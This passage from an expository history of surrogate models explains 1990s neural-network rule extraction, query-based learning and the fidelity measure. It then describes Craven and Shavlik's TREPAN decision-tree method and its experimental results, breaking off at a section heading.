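# From Rule Extraction to Distillation and LIME: Surrogate Models of Neural Networks since the 1990s

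## Opaque networks and the idea of a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained on the outputs of a more complex one, called the *target model*. The target model tends to be accurate but may be too hard to inspect or require too much computation to run. The surrogate reproduces its outputs in a form that people can read or a smaller machine can run. Researchers began developing the idea around 1990 to extract readable rules from neural networks. Model compression and knowledge distillation later used surrogates to shrink large models, and LIME used them to explain predictions, building a separate surrogate for each one.

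### Why nobody could read the network

A typical network of the time had a layer of input units (roughly one per feature of the case at hand), a layer of hidden units, and one or more output units whose activations gave the class. Each hidden or output unit *i* takes a weighted sum of the activations below it and adds a constant, its bias:

$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j + \theta_i$$

An S-shaped function then maps the result to a value, usually between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone who has the network can print every weight.

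Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* why the printout of weights doesn't help much. A single weight is easy to interpret, but a typical network had hundreds or thousands of them. Hidden units also combine features, so the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, a symptom that counts towards a diagnosis in one patient can count against it in the next. The hidden units also rarely correspond to anything a doctor or a biologist has a word for. A meaningful concept is often spread over many units, and each unit helps represent several concepts.

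Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a trained network to Fermat's note about his last theorem, which announced a wonderful discovery without saying what it was. A biologist who trains a network on DNA sequences would like to know which features mattered, since they may be new discoveries. In medicine the concern is more about trust, because people want to know how a diagnostic system reaches its decisions before they rely on it. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might not reach their full potential.

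Craven argued for keeping neural networks, rather than replacing them with a readable model such as a decision tree, because networks predicted better on some problems. He cited several comparisons from around 1990. He wanted a second model that people could understand and that closely approximated the network's predictions. Researchers called the task of producing one *rule extraction*. The second model is a surrogate, although they did not generally use that word.

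### Two ways to get the rules out

Craven's toy example is a network with five true/false inputs and one output unit. The input weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. True counts as 1 and false as 0, and the network outputs "yes" when the weighted sum plus the bias is greater than zero.

*Decompositional* extraction starts from the weights. Without x₁ the sum can reach at most 8, which is short of 9, so x₁ has to be true. It contributes 6, and the rest must supply more than 3. The inputs x₂ and x₃ add 4 each, x₅ takes 4 away, and x₄ does nothing. A little arithmetic gives the whole behaviour of the network in one line: "yes" if x₁ is true and at least two of {x₂, x₃, not x₅} hold. The second half of that line is an *m-of-n test*, a condition that holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold. (Craven writes the same thing as three separate if-then rules.)

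*Pedagogical* extraction never looks at a weight. It feeds inputs to the network and records what comes out:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The first two rows show that x₅ can flip the answer, and the third shows that x₃ can flip it back. There are only 32 possible inputs, so a person could fill in the whole table and find the same rule.

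For a network with hidden units, a decompositional method writes rules for each unit and then chains them together. This works if every unit is close to fully on or fully off, which Towell and Shavlik assumed, noting that a small change to the units' squashing function would help to ensure it. Craven questioned this assumption because hidden units often use intermediate values. He also pointed out that unit-by-unit rule sets grow with the size of the network even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated. Finding the rules for a single unit also takes a lot of computation, because the straightforward algorithm looks for every subset of incoming links that is enough to switch the unit on, and the number of subsets doubles with each link. Towell and Shavlik capped this search and still ended up with about 300 rules for each of their two molecular biology problems. Their better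 idea was to group links of similar weight, which in one small example turned four separate rules into "3 of {B, C, D, not E}".

The pedagogical approach ignores hidden units, but the network's table of inputs and outputs can be too large to list in full. Thirty true/false inputs produce more than a billion rows, and a single real-valued input makes the table infinite. Anyone using this approach therefore has to choose which rows to query, and that choice strongly affects the result.

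Craven's thesis calls pedagogical methods "global" and decompositional ones "local", but these terms now draw a different distinction. A *global surrogate* covers the target's behaviour over all its inputs, while a *local surrogate* covers it only near one input. The words "pedagogical" and "decompositional" come from the survey by Andrews and colleagues, as does "eclectic", for hybrids that examine the units but write rules directly from inputs to outputs.

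### Oracles and queries

The theory of learning by asking questions came from outside neural networks. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that must identify an unknown set and can question an *oracle*, a source of correct answers. The simplest kind of question is the *membership query*, which asks whether a particular item is in the set. In her poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. If the learner asks about a first hand with two twos and a second with two jacks, the oracle answers no.

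Angluin, who mostly had human experts in mind as the source of answers, noted that a program learning to recognise tumours might need to make up X-rays to ask about, and that realistic ones are hard to make up. A trained network partly removes this difficulty, because it classifies any input of the right format, instantly and as often as needed. But its answer may not be worth knowing when the input is an *off-distribution query*, a synthetic case unlike any that occurs in real data.

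A network can't supply everything in Angluin's framework, though. Her *equivalence query* submits a complete hypothesis and gets back either a yes or a counterexample. Running a network on single inputs can't provide this directly unless you try every input. Angluin's substitute was to draw random examples, check the hypothesis on each, and accept it if enough of them agree. This guarantees only that the hypothesis is probably close to the truth under the distribution that produced the examples.

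She also showed that exact identification can take a very large number of queries when the target has a rare behaviour. Suppose the target outputs yes for exactly one string of 20 binary digits and no for all the others. In the worst case, a learner needs 2²⁰ − 1 membership queries, slightly over a million, to identify that string.

### Fidelity

Two different numbers describe how good a surrogate's answers are. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. *Fidelity* is the share on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer, whether or not it is true. For a target *f* and a surrogate *g*,

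$$F = P_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

where *D* is the distribution from which the inputs *x* come. Angluin's measure of the difference between two sets, the probability that a random draw lands in one but not the other, is exactly 1 − *F*.

Fidelity depends on the input distribution *D*. In the five-input example, the crude surrogate "yes if x₁ and x₂ are both true" disagrees with the network on four of the 32 possible inputs, so its fidelity is 87.5 per cent if all inputs are equally likely. All four disagreements occur where x₂ and x₃ differ. If x₂ and x₃ are two lab tests that always give the same result in real patients, fidelity on those patients is 100 per cent, though neither model has changed. On cases where x₁ is true and the two tests differ, it is only 50 per cent. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

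A trivial surrogate can also have high fidelity. The five-input network outputs "no" for 24 of its 32 inputs, so a surrogate that always outputs "no" has 75 per cent fidelity under the uniform distribution. For the target with a single hidden string, the same surrogate has more than 99.999 per cent fidelity, even though it misses the string, which is the target's only interesting feature.

Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other when both are measured over the same *D*. With two classes, if the target is right 90 per cent of the time and the surrogate agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, the surrogate's accuracy is between 85 and 95 per cent. But the two measure different things. A surrogate that copies the target's mistakes describes the target well, even though its own predictions are wrong in those cases. Somebody checking a diagnostic network for errors wants those mistakes copied.

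The distribution of inputs matters during training as well as in the final test. The *query distribution* is the distribution of the inputs given to the target. Craven considered drawing them uniformly, which makes sense if the description should be equally faithful everywhere. He preferred to follow the distribution of real cases, because a short description that is faithful everywhere may not exist, and it is better to use the available detail where cases occur.

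*Comprehensibility*, how easily people can inspect and understand a model, has no definition this precise. Researchers usually measure it by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023). These are measures of size, and even a short rule can be hard to understand.

### From searching to learning

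The earliest forerunner, Gallant's MACIE system from the mid-1980s, aimed to justify individual conclusions rather than describe a whole network. It was an expert system (a program that gives advice as a human specialist would) with a network in place of the usual hand-written rules. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, found it amusing that the system justified its conclusions with IF-THEN rules when its knowledge base contained none.

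His worked example shows how that is possible. The system chooses whichever of three conclusions has the highest weighted sum of inputs, which count +1 for true and −1 for false. V2 is known to be true, and V1 and V3 are unknown. The sums so far are 1 for G1, −3 for G2 and 4 for G3. The unknown inputs can shift G2 relative to G3 by at most 2, and G2 is 7 behind, so it cannot win. The system then asks the user for V3. If V3 is true, G1 wins, and if it is false, G3 wins, whatever the value of V1. When V3 is true, "IF V2 and V3 THEN G1" is a correct justification of the decision, even though the system stores only a grid of integers. The rule covers only that case and does not describe the network as a whole.

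Saito and Nakano tried to describe the whole network in 1988. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first rule-extraction method to that year. According to Craven, Saito and Nakano searched through possible rules, starting with the shortest. Each feature can appear in a rule as true, appear as false, or be absent, so n features allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. Saito and Nakano therefore limited the number of conditions per rule. A limit of three, for example, leaves fewer than 10,000 candidates for 20 features. They also considered only combinations that occurred in the training data.

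To test a candidate rule, they ran the network twice. The first run switched on only the inputs that the rule requires to be true. The second run also switched on the inputs that the rule requires to be false. If the network's answer changed from yes to no, they accepted the rule. Each run is in effect a membership query, but two queries are weak evidence for a rule that may cover thousands of input combinations. An input that the rule doesn't mention stays off in both runs, so the test can't detect whether switching it on would change the answer. Craven notes that the procedure can accept overly general rules for this reason. Gallant later developed a stricter test, which propagates the whole range of possible values for the unmentioned inputs through the network. It accepts only valid rules but sometimes misses the most general ones.

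In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. The target to be learned is the network's behaviour, so training examples are not scarce, because the network can label as many new inputs as needed. They gave algorithms for extracting plain if-then rules and m-of-n rules, and reported experiments in which their method was more efficient than conventional search.

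A learner that needs only labelled inputs can work on any model that produces labels, so the model's internal structure matters much less. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, uses this idea to learn a decision tree by querying a network.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers on rule extraction that met their criteria. Many date from the 1990s. The field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did, and has recently picked up again. In between, people with other purposes were also training simple models on the outputs of complicated ones, and they faced the same choices about which inputs to query and what to count as agreement. How much did these later surrogate methods inherit from the 1990s, what did they drop, and what did they have to rediscover?

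## TREPAN: a decision tree learned by querying a network

TREPAN takes a trained network and its training data and returns a decision tree that approximates the network. Craven and Shavlik presented it at a 1995 conference (proceedings published in 1996), and Craven's 1996 thesis contains a longer version with several changes. Craven chose the name as a metaphor, since trepanning means drilling a hole in a skull, and also expanded it as "Trees parroting networks".

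A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. The input starts at the root, and the outcome of each test sends it down a branch until it reaches a leaf, which carries a class. Standard programs such as C4.5 and CART grow a tree from labelled examples. They pick the test that best separates the classes, divide the examples by its outcome, and repeat the process on each part. The parts shrink quickly, so after five even splits, 1,000 examples leave only about 31 at each node for choosing the next test. TREPAN avoids this shortage because it can have the network label more inputs at any node. Most of its design concerns which new inputs to generate.

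### Growing the tree one node at a time

TREPAN first runs the network on all its training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's outputs, because the tree is meant to describe the network, including its mistakes. For example, if a patient had heart disease but the network's output was "healthy", TREPAN labels that example "healthy" when building the tree.

The tree begins as a single leaf labeled with the network's most common output. TREPAN keeps a queue of leaves that it could still expand. With each leaf, it stores the training examples that reach it, the synthetic examples drawn for it, and the conditions an input must meet to reach it. TREPAN takes the leaf at the head of the queue, gives it a test, and creates a child for each outcome. It then adds any child that needs further splitting to the queue.

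The order of the queue depends on a score for each node *N*:

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

TREPAN first expands the leaf *N* with the highest value of reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*)), where reach(*N*) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at *N* and fidelity(*N*) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. This product is the share of all inputs that arrive at *N* and that the tree classifies differently from the network. Summed over all leaves, it gives the whole tree's disagreement with the network, 1 − *F*, as estimated from TREPAN's own sample. A leaf with 95 per cent fidelity that receives half of all inputs scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it before a leaf with 60 per cent fidelity that receives 1 per cent of inputs, which scores 0.004.

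C4.5 does not need such a queue. Its stopping rule at each node depends only on that node, so the order of expansion does not change the final tree. TREPAN's user can cap the size of the tree, and then the order determines which splits fit under the cap. Each expansion also produces a complete tree with one more test than the last, so a single run yields a series of increasingly detailed descriptions.

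Craven and Shavlik had extracted rules in 1994. Craven later chose trees partly because, as a set of rules grows, it becomes harder to find the inputs that no rule covers yet. A tree assigns a class to every input from the start, so the remaining job is to find where it disagrees with the network, which is much easier.

### Filling a node with synthetic cases

TREPAN chooses a test for a node only after it has a minimum number of examples there. Craven and Shavlik set the minimum to 1,000 in the paper, and Craven raised it to 10,000 in his thesis. If 80 training examples reach a node and the minimum is 1,000, TREPAN draws 920 synthetic examples and the network labels them.

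The synthetic inputs must reach the node, so they must match the outcome of every test on the path from the root. If the root tests whether cholesterol is above 200 and the node lies on the "yes" branch, every input drawn for that node must have cholesterol above 200. TREPAN therefore draws the cholesterol value only from that range.

An m-of-n test on the path is harder to handle because an input can satisfy it in several ways. TREPAN picks one of the n conditions at random, favouring those that are more likely to hold, and requires the input to meet it. It repeats this until the test is satisfied, then draws the remaining features as usual. To make an input fail the test, TREPAN does the same with negated conditions until the input meets n − m + 1 of them.

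Two m-of-n tests on the same path could require conflicting values of the same feature. Finding values that satisfy many such tests at once is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known efficient method always works. TREPAN avoids this problem by never using the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Craven thought this restriction also made the trees easier to read.

### The query distribution

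The constraints determine which inputs TREPAN may draw at a node, but not how often it should draw each one. Craven wanted these frequencies to follow real cases, because under uniform sampling a tree for a heart-disease network could use its few tests on combinations of symptoms that never occur in patients.

The simplest way to follow the real distribution is to use real inputs. Their true labels don't matter, because the network labels them. Craven suggested using uncharacterised DNA sequences, which were plentiful, and sensor readings saved from a robot. By default, though, TREPAN uses the training set to model the distribution of each feature separately.

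For a discrete feature it counts how often each value occurs. For a continuous feature it uses *kernel density estimation*, which puts a small bell curve on each of the m training values and averages the curves:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\; e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where μⱼ is the feature's value in the j-th example. With 100 examples each curve has a width of 0.1, and with 10,000 it has a width of 0.01, so the estimate gets sharper as the data grow. (The width takes no account of the feature's units, so the formula makes most sense for features on a common scale such as 0 to 1.)

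This model ignores how features depend on each other. For example, two lab tests might always agree in real patients, with each positive half the time. If TREPAN draws their values separately, they disagree in half of the synthetic patients, which makes those queries off-distribution. The network still labels them, and TREPAN fits the tree to those labels along with the others.

Craven's thesis partly fixes this by re-estimating the distributions at individual nodes, using only the training examples that reach them. Once the tree has split on the first lab test, every training example on the positive branch is also positive on the second, so the new estimate generates only positive results for the second test and the contradiction disappears. This doesn't help with queries at the root, because the tree must first split on one of the related features.

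A local estimate also uses fewer examples, so it can be worse than the one it replaces. TREPAN therefore compares the training examples at the node with those at the nearest ancestor that has its own model. It checks each feature that the path hasn't already constrained, using a χ² test for discrete features and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) for continuous ones. If any feature differs significantly, the node gets a new model. Otherwise it inherits the ancestor's. With dozens of features, one will often look different by chance, so Craven made each test stricter in proportion to the number of features. A node with very few examples will rarely show a significant difference, so it will usually keep the ancestor's model.

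### Searching for an m-of-n test

Once a node has enough cases, TREPAN looks for a test that separates the network's classes. In the thesis it scores each candidate by *information gain*, the drop in uncertainty about the class once the outcome of the test is known. For a set of cases *S* in which class *j* makes up a share *pⱼ*, the uncertainty in bits is

$$\text{info}(S) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

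An even mix of two classes has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a set with only one class has 0. The gain of a test is info(*S*) minus the average uncertainty of the subsets it creates, weighted by their sizes. Craven and Shavlik's paper uses a variant, the gain ratio, which corrects the gain's bias towards tests with many outcomes. Craven dropped the gain ratio in the thesis because all of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes.

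The search begins with single-feature tests. A feature with several values gives one candidate per value ("is the colour red?"), and a continuous feature gives a set of thresholds. The best of these becomes the seed for an m-of-n test. TREPAN then tries to enlarge it with two moves, both taken from ID2-of-3, a decision-tree program that Murphy and Pazzani published in 1991:

- Add a condition and leave m alone, so that 2-of-{a, b} becomes 2-of-{a, b, c}. This makes the test easier to pass.
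- Add a condition and raise m by one, so that 2-of-{a, b} becomes 3-of-{a, b, c}. This makes it harder to pass.

In the paper, the search keeps the best test found so far and stops when neither move improves it. This greedy search can go wrong at the first step. Craven's example is a network that computes 2-of-{not x₁, not x₂, not x₃}. The single tests "x₁" and "not x₁" divide the cases identically and have the same gain, but a search that starts from "x₁" never reaches the right answer. In the thesis, TREPAN keeps the two best candidates at each step, so it can pursue both.

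With so many possible enlargements, some will improve the gain slightly by chance. The thesis version therefore accepts a larger test only if it divides the cases in a significantly different way. At the end, it also drops any condition whose removal doesn't reduce the gain.

The effort is worthwhile because single-feature trees need many nodes to express this kind of condition. To represent "at least 5 of these 10", an ordinary tree needs 461 internal nodes, while TREPAN needs one. That one node may still be hard for a person to read. An appendix to Craven's thesis shows a tree for recognising protein-coding DNA that has only two internal nodes. One tests for at least 11 of 13 conditions and the other for at least 14 of 28, where each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter stretch of DNA.

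### One split by hand

A hypothetical network decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist. It has three yes/no inputs, fever, cough and rash, with weights 4, 2 and 2 and a bias of −5. TREPAN has no access to the weights. The network outputs "refer" when the sum is above zero, which happens when the patient has a fever and at least one of the other two symptoms.

The training set has 200 patients. Fever occurs in 40 per cent of them, and cough and rash each occur in half, independently of everything else. The network refers 30 per cent of such patients, so the initial one-leaf tree labels every patient "don't refer" and has a fidelity of 70 per cent. At the root, testing fever alone has a gain of 0.56 bits, while testing cough or rash alone has a gain of 0.03. Suppose TREPAN splits on fever.

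The network never refers patients without a fever, so that branch scores 0.6 × 0 = 0 and needs no further splitting. The network refers three in four patients on the fever branch. TREPAN labels that leaf "refer" and gives it a score of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so it goes to the front of the queue.

Eighty of the 200 training patients have a fever, so with a minimum of 1,000 TREPAN has to draw 920 more. For each one it fixes fever at "yes" and draws cough and rash from their frequencies. Say one draw gives a cough and no rash. The network computes 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and outputs "refer", and the labelled case joins the node's sample. On average the full sample has 250 cases of each combination of cough and rash, and its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. The search takes cough as its seed (rash would do equally well) and tries both moves:

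| Test | Cases that pass | Cases that fail | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough | 500, all "refer" | 500, of which 250 "refer" | 0.31 |
| at least 1 of {cough, rash} | 750, all "refer" | 250, none "refer" | 0.81 |
| 2 of {cough, rash} | 250, all "refer" | 750, of which 500 "refer" | 0.12 |

The test in the middle row removes all the uncertainty, so TREPAN uses it. The tree's estimated fidelity rises from 70 per cent with no tests to 90 per cent with one and 100 per cent with two.

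The new "refer" leaf also shows a small flaw in how TREPAN draws inputs for m-of-n tests. To make a patient for this leaf, it sets fever to "yes", picks cough or rash with equal probability and sets that to "yes" too, then draws the other according to its frequency. Half of the patients made this way have both cough and rash, compared with only a third of the patients at this leaf in the distribution TREPAN is meant to copy. The difference is harmless here because the network refers all of them, but it would distort the sample at a leaf with mixed classes.

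### When to stop

TREPAN turns a node into a permanent leaf when the network almost certainly gives a single class to everything there. It can't check every input, so it keeps drawing cases until either a second class turns up or the run of identical labels is long enough. To be confident at level 1 − α that the other classes make up less than a share ε of the inputs at the node, it needs

$$n = \frac{z_\alpha^2\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

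cases with the same label, where z_α is the matching cut-off of the normal distribution. Craven and Shavlik set both parameters to 0.05 in the paper, which works out at 52 cases.

A sample of 52 will usually miss rare behaviour. If the network classifies one input in 1,000 differently at some node, all 52 labels will be the same about 95 per cent of the time, and TREPAN will close the node. The thesis version would almost certainly detect the difference, because it uses 10,000 cases at each node before labelling it. But even 10,000 uniform draws have only about a 1 per cent chance of including Angluin's single hidden string of 20 digits.

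The second limit is on the size of the whole tree. The user sets a maximum number of internal nodes, which was 15 in the paper's experiments and 31 in the thesis, the sizes of full binary trees with four and five levels of tests. In some problems, no finite tree would match the network exactly. For example, if the boundary between two classes runs diagonally across two continuous features, a tree that compares single features with thresholds can only approximate it with a staircase. A lower maximum keeps the tree short enough to read but can reduce its fidelity to the network.

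The largest tree isn't always the most faithful on new cases, so the thesis version also sets aside a tenth of the training data, measures the fidelity of each tree in the series on those examples, and returns the best one. Finally, it merges any branches whose leaves all predict the same class, which makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

C4.5 and CART instead rely mainly on growing an oversized tree and then pruning it. The usual argument for this is that a test may look useless until a later test builds on it, and stopping early would miss such tests. Craven kept early stopping because the user's limit on tree size ruled out large trees anyway. He also saw little sign of the problem in practice, and suggested that m-of-n tests might be less prone to it than single-feature tests.

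### Why any classifier would do

TREPAN uses the network only to submit inputs and read off their classes. It therefore requires only that the network accept a list of feature values and output a class, or something TREPAN can convert into one. It can be applied regardless of the network's number of layers, type of unit or training method.

TREPAN can also describe models other than a single neural network. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could be used on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by comparing it with stored examples and has no weights to inspect. In his thesis, Craven applied TREPAN to ensembles of twenty networks each, and he believed he was the first to use a rule-extraction method on something other than a single network.

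Many earlier methods needed a particular architecture or a special training procedure that made the weights easier to interpret. Craven thought these methods avoided the problem of explaining the network people wanted to use, because a network trained in a special way may learn something different and predict less well.

When a description of the whole model would be too complicated, Craven suggested using the same interface to describe what the model does in one context, by holding some features fixed and varying the rest. This is close to what people now call a local surrogate. He also suggested using a single hidden unit as the target, which would turn TREPAN into a tool for decompositional extraction.

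TREPAN also scales well to large inputs. The search for m-of-n tests takes most of the time, and Craven showed that the computation needed to expand a node grows at worst as m²n³v², for m cases, n features and at most v values per discrete feature. Raising the minimum sample from 1,000 to 10,000 can therefore multiply the work by 100, but the work grows far more slowly with the number of features than the 3ⁿ candidate rules that earlier search methods faced.

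Craven and Shavlik had an alternative to membership queries. Their 1994 method used the *subset query*, also from Angluin, which asks whether every input in some region belongs to a given class. A positive answer proves a rule for all the inputs it covers. Such a proof is easy to get for a single unit. In the five-input network from the previous section, take the rule "yes if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false". The sum is lowest when x₃ and x₄ are both 0, and it is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. That is still positive, so this one calculation proves the rule for all four combinations of x₃ and x₄.

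This shortcut fails when a network has hidden units, because the input value that is least favourable for one hidden unit may be the most favourable for another. The best method available was Thrun's validity interval analysis of 1995, a more powerful version of Gallant's test that works with ranges of values. Like Gallant's test, it treats the hidden units in a layer as independent, so it considers combinations of values that can never occur together and often confirms only narrower versions of true rules.

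Craven gave this as one reason for switching to membership queries. His other reasons were that these queries are simpler to answer, take less computation, and work with almost any model. The switch meant that he could no longer prove a rule correct, because membership queries, like Angluin's random checks, can show only that a rule is probably close to correct.

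## What the TREPAN experiments showed about fidelity

Craven tested TREPAN on six classification problems and on two networks that other researchers had built for their own purposes. The results offer five lessons about fidelity. It should be measured separately from accuracy, on real cases kept out of training. It depends on where the queries come from, and it can fall when queries ignore dependencies between features. Raising it usually takes a larger tree. An average fidelity figure doesn't show which inputs the surrogate and the target disagree on. The evidence for these lessons is uneven, and the evidence about dependencies comes mainly from a single data set.

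The six problems were recognising protein-coding stretches of bacterial DNA (coding); diagnosing heart disease (heart); assigning stress to the letters of English words (NETtalk); recognising promoters, the DNA sites where a gene starts being copied (promoter); diagnosing faults on local telephone lines (telephone); and predicting the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes (voting). The telephone target was an ensemble of twenty networks, which together had more than 10,000 weights and biases on average. The other targets were single networks with at most one hidden layer. Craven picked problems on which networks predict better than ordinary decision trees, since there is little point in extracting a tree from a network if an ordinary tree predicts just as well.

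For each problem he split the data into ten parts (four for coding), trained on all but one part, tested on the part left out, and repeated this until he had tested on every part. The table gives the average results as percentages of test cases.

| Problem | Number of cases | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coding | 20,000 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 94.1 |
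| heart | 303 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 96.0 |
| NETtalk | 5,438 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 91.0 |
| promoter | 468 | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| telephone | 2,686 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 89.3 |
| voting | 435 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 96.8 |

(Craven's summary of the same chapter gives 97.7 for voting.)

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six problems, and the difference was statistically significant on four. C4.5 tests only one feature at each node, so Craven also ran an improved version of ID2-of-3, which learns m-of-n trees directly from the data. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than that program's on five problems but less accurate on NETtalk, which Craven thought was due to his limit on tree size. On these problems, which were chosen because networks do well on them, learning from the network usually gave a more accurate tree than learning from the data.

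### Fidelity needs its own measurement

In the heart results in Craven and Shavlik's paper, the network was right about 84.5 per cent of patients and the tree about 81.8 per cent. The tree's fidelity to the network was 94.1 per cent, so the two disagreed on 5.9 per cent of patients. This is more than twice the 2.7-point difference in accuracy, so subtracting one accuracy figure from the other understates how often the tree departs from the network.

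With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. The tree *spoils* a case if the network was right and *corrects* it if the network was wrong. The spoiled and corrected shares add up to 1 − *F*, and the difference between them is the gap in accuracy. Writing *A* for accuracy, with *f* the network and *g* the tree as before,

$$\text{spoiled} = \frac{(1-F) + (A_f - A_g)}{2}, \qquad \text{corrected} = \frac{(1-F) - (A_f - A_g)}{2}$$

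For the heart data, this gives (5.9 + 2.7)/2 = 4.3 per cent spoiled and (5.9 − 2.7)/2 = 1.6 per cent corrected, or roughly 13 and 5 of the 303 patients. The corrections partly offset the spoiled cases in the accuracy figure, but the tree describes the network wrongly in all 18 cases.

Fidelity and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Craven's thesis version of TREPAN raised fidelity on the promoter problem from the paper's 85.7 per cent to 89.1, while the accuracy of the trees fell from 87.6 to 87.4. The accuracy change is too small to mean much, but measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improvement in fidelity. On the telephone problem, the target model was right only 65.3 per cent of the time, yet the tree agreed with it on 89.3 per cent of cases.

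Craven measured fidelity on the same test cases as accuracy for two reasons. TREPAN had not seen those cases, so the estimate was unbiased, and they came from the real distribution, so each kind of case counted in proportion to how often it occurs. A score on TREPAN's own synthetic cases would not reflect those frequencies, and it could be high even if the tree matched the network poorly on real inputs.

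Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often a C4.5 tree agrees with the network. TREPAN's fidelity figures need that baseline because any two decent models of the same data will agree on most cases. The accuracy figures do put limits on C4.5's fidelity. On heart, C4.5 was 9.9 points less accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 9.9 per cent of patients. C4.5's fidelity was therefore at most 90.1 per cent, compared with 96.0 for TREPAN. On the other five problems, the accuracy figures don't show which tree was closer to the network. On voting, for example, a C4.5 tree could have agreed with the network on anything from 81.9 to 97.5 per cent of cases, compared with 96.8 for TREPAN. TREPAN was probably closer on most problems, since it learned from the network's labels.

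*NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for turning a network into a list of rules, includes a comparison that Craven lacked, between a decision tree trained on the data alone and one trained on the network's labels for the same data. The second tree is a simplified TREPAN without synthetic queries, so the comparison shows what the network's labels contribute by themselves.

### Fidelity depends on where the queries come from

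Craven ran *lesion experiments*, which remove or change one component of an algorithm and compare the result with the intact version. He grew trees of up to 31 internal nodes and measured their fidelity on the test cases after each new node. One variant of TREPAN drew its synthetic cases uniformly instead of following the frequencies in the training data. Another learned only from the training examples, labeled by the network.

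| Problem | Uniform sampling | No synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| coding | no clear loss | little difference |
| heart | worse | worse |
| NETtalk | worse | worse |
| promoter | no clear loss | worse |
| telephone | much worse | better |
| voting | no clear loss | little difference |

Uniform sampling did the most harm on the telephone problem. According to Craven, TREPAN used its splits there on regions of the input space that hardly ever contain real cases. However, his test favours realistic queries because it scores the trees on real cases.

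The coding results probably changed so little because each training set had about 15,000 real examples. TREPAN required 10,000 cases at a node, so it needed no synthetic ones at the root. A heart training set had only about 270 examples, so over 97 per cent of the cases at the root were synthetic.

Without synthetic cases, the heart and promoter trees ran out of training examples to separate before they reached 31 nodes. Their fidelity often got worse as they grew, because the later splits fitted noise in a very small sample. On NETtalk, fidelity didn't decline but stayed below that of the full version throughout. So for half of the problems, querying the network on synthetic inputs made the surrogate clearly more faithful on real ones.

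### Queries that ignore dependencies can mislead

On the telephone problem, TREPAN's fidelity rose from 89.3 per cent to over 95 per cent when it ran without its synthetic cases. Craven attributed this to the many known dependencies between features in the telephone data. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so its synthetic cases combined values that don't occur together in real faults.

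The ranking of the three versions fits this explanation. Uniform sampling, the least realistic, gave the worst trees. Sampling each feature from its own frequencies gave better ones, and using only real cases gave the best. Each training set had about 2,400 real cases, which was enough to learn from, but TREPAN required at least 10,000 cases, so synthetic cases made up three-quarters of the sample at the root and a larger share further down the tree.

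Still, dependencies can't be the whole explanation. Neighbouring letters in English words depend heavily on each other (a q almost always comes before a u), yet synthetic cases helped on NETtalk. They made little difference on the voting problem, even though votes in Congress tend to follow party lines. The harm presumably depends on how the target behaves on the impossible combinations and how much the tree would gain from a larger sample. Craven didn't separate these possibilities. The telephone data were proprietary, so his thesis doesn't print a tree from that problem.

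TREPAN already had a partial remedy, which was to re-estimate the query distribution locally at individual nodes. This made almost no difference on any of the six problems. Craven suggested that possibly the local estimates were no more realistic than the global ones, or that more realistic queries don't help. The telephone result counts against the second explanation, at least on that problem, because replacing the synthetic cases with real ones helped a great deal. More likely, the local estimates failed to capture the dependencies that mattered, especially near the root, where they help little and a poor choice affects the whole tree.

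Craven proposed using a *Bayesian network*, a model of how features depend on each other, as the query distribution. If two lab tests always agree, the network would draw one result and then draw the other from its frequencies given the first, so the contradictory patient would never appear. An expert in the field can supply the dependencies. TREPAN would also need an algorithm for drawing cases that satisfy all the tests above a node, which is harder when features aren't independent. Craven left this for future work, so he never tested whether better queries would have improved the telephone trees.

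### Higher fidelity usually takes a larger tree

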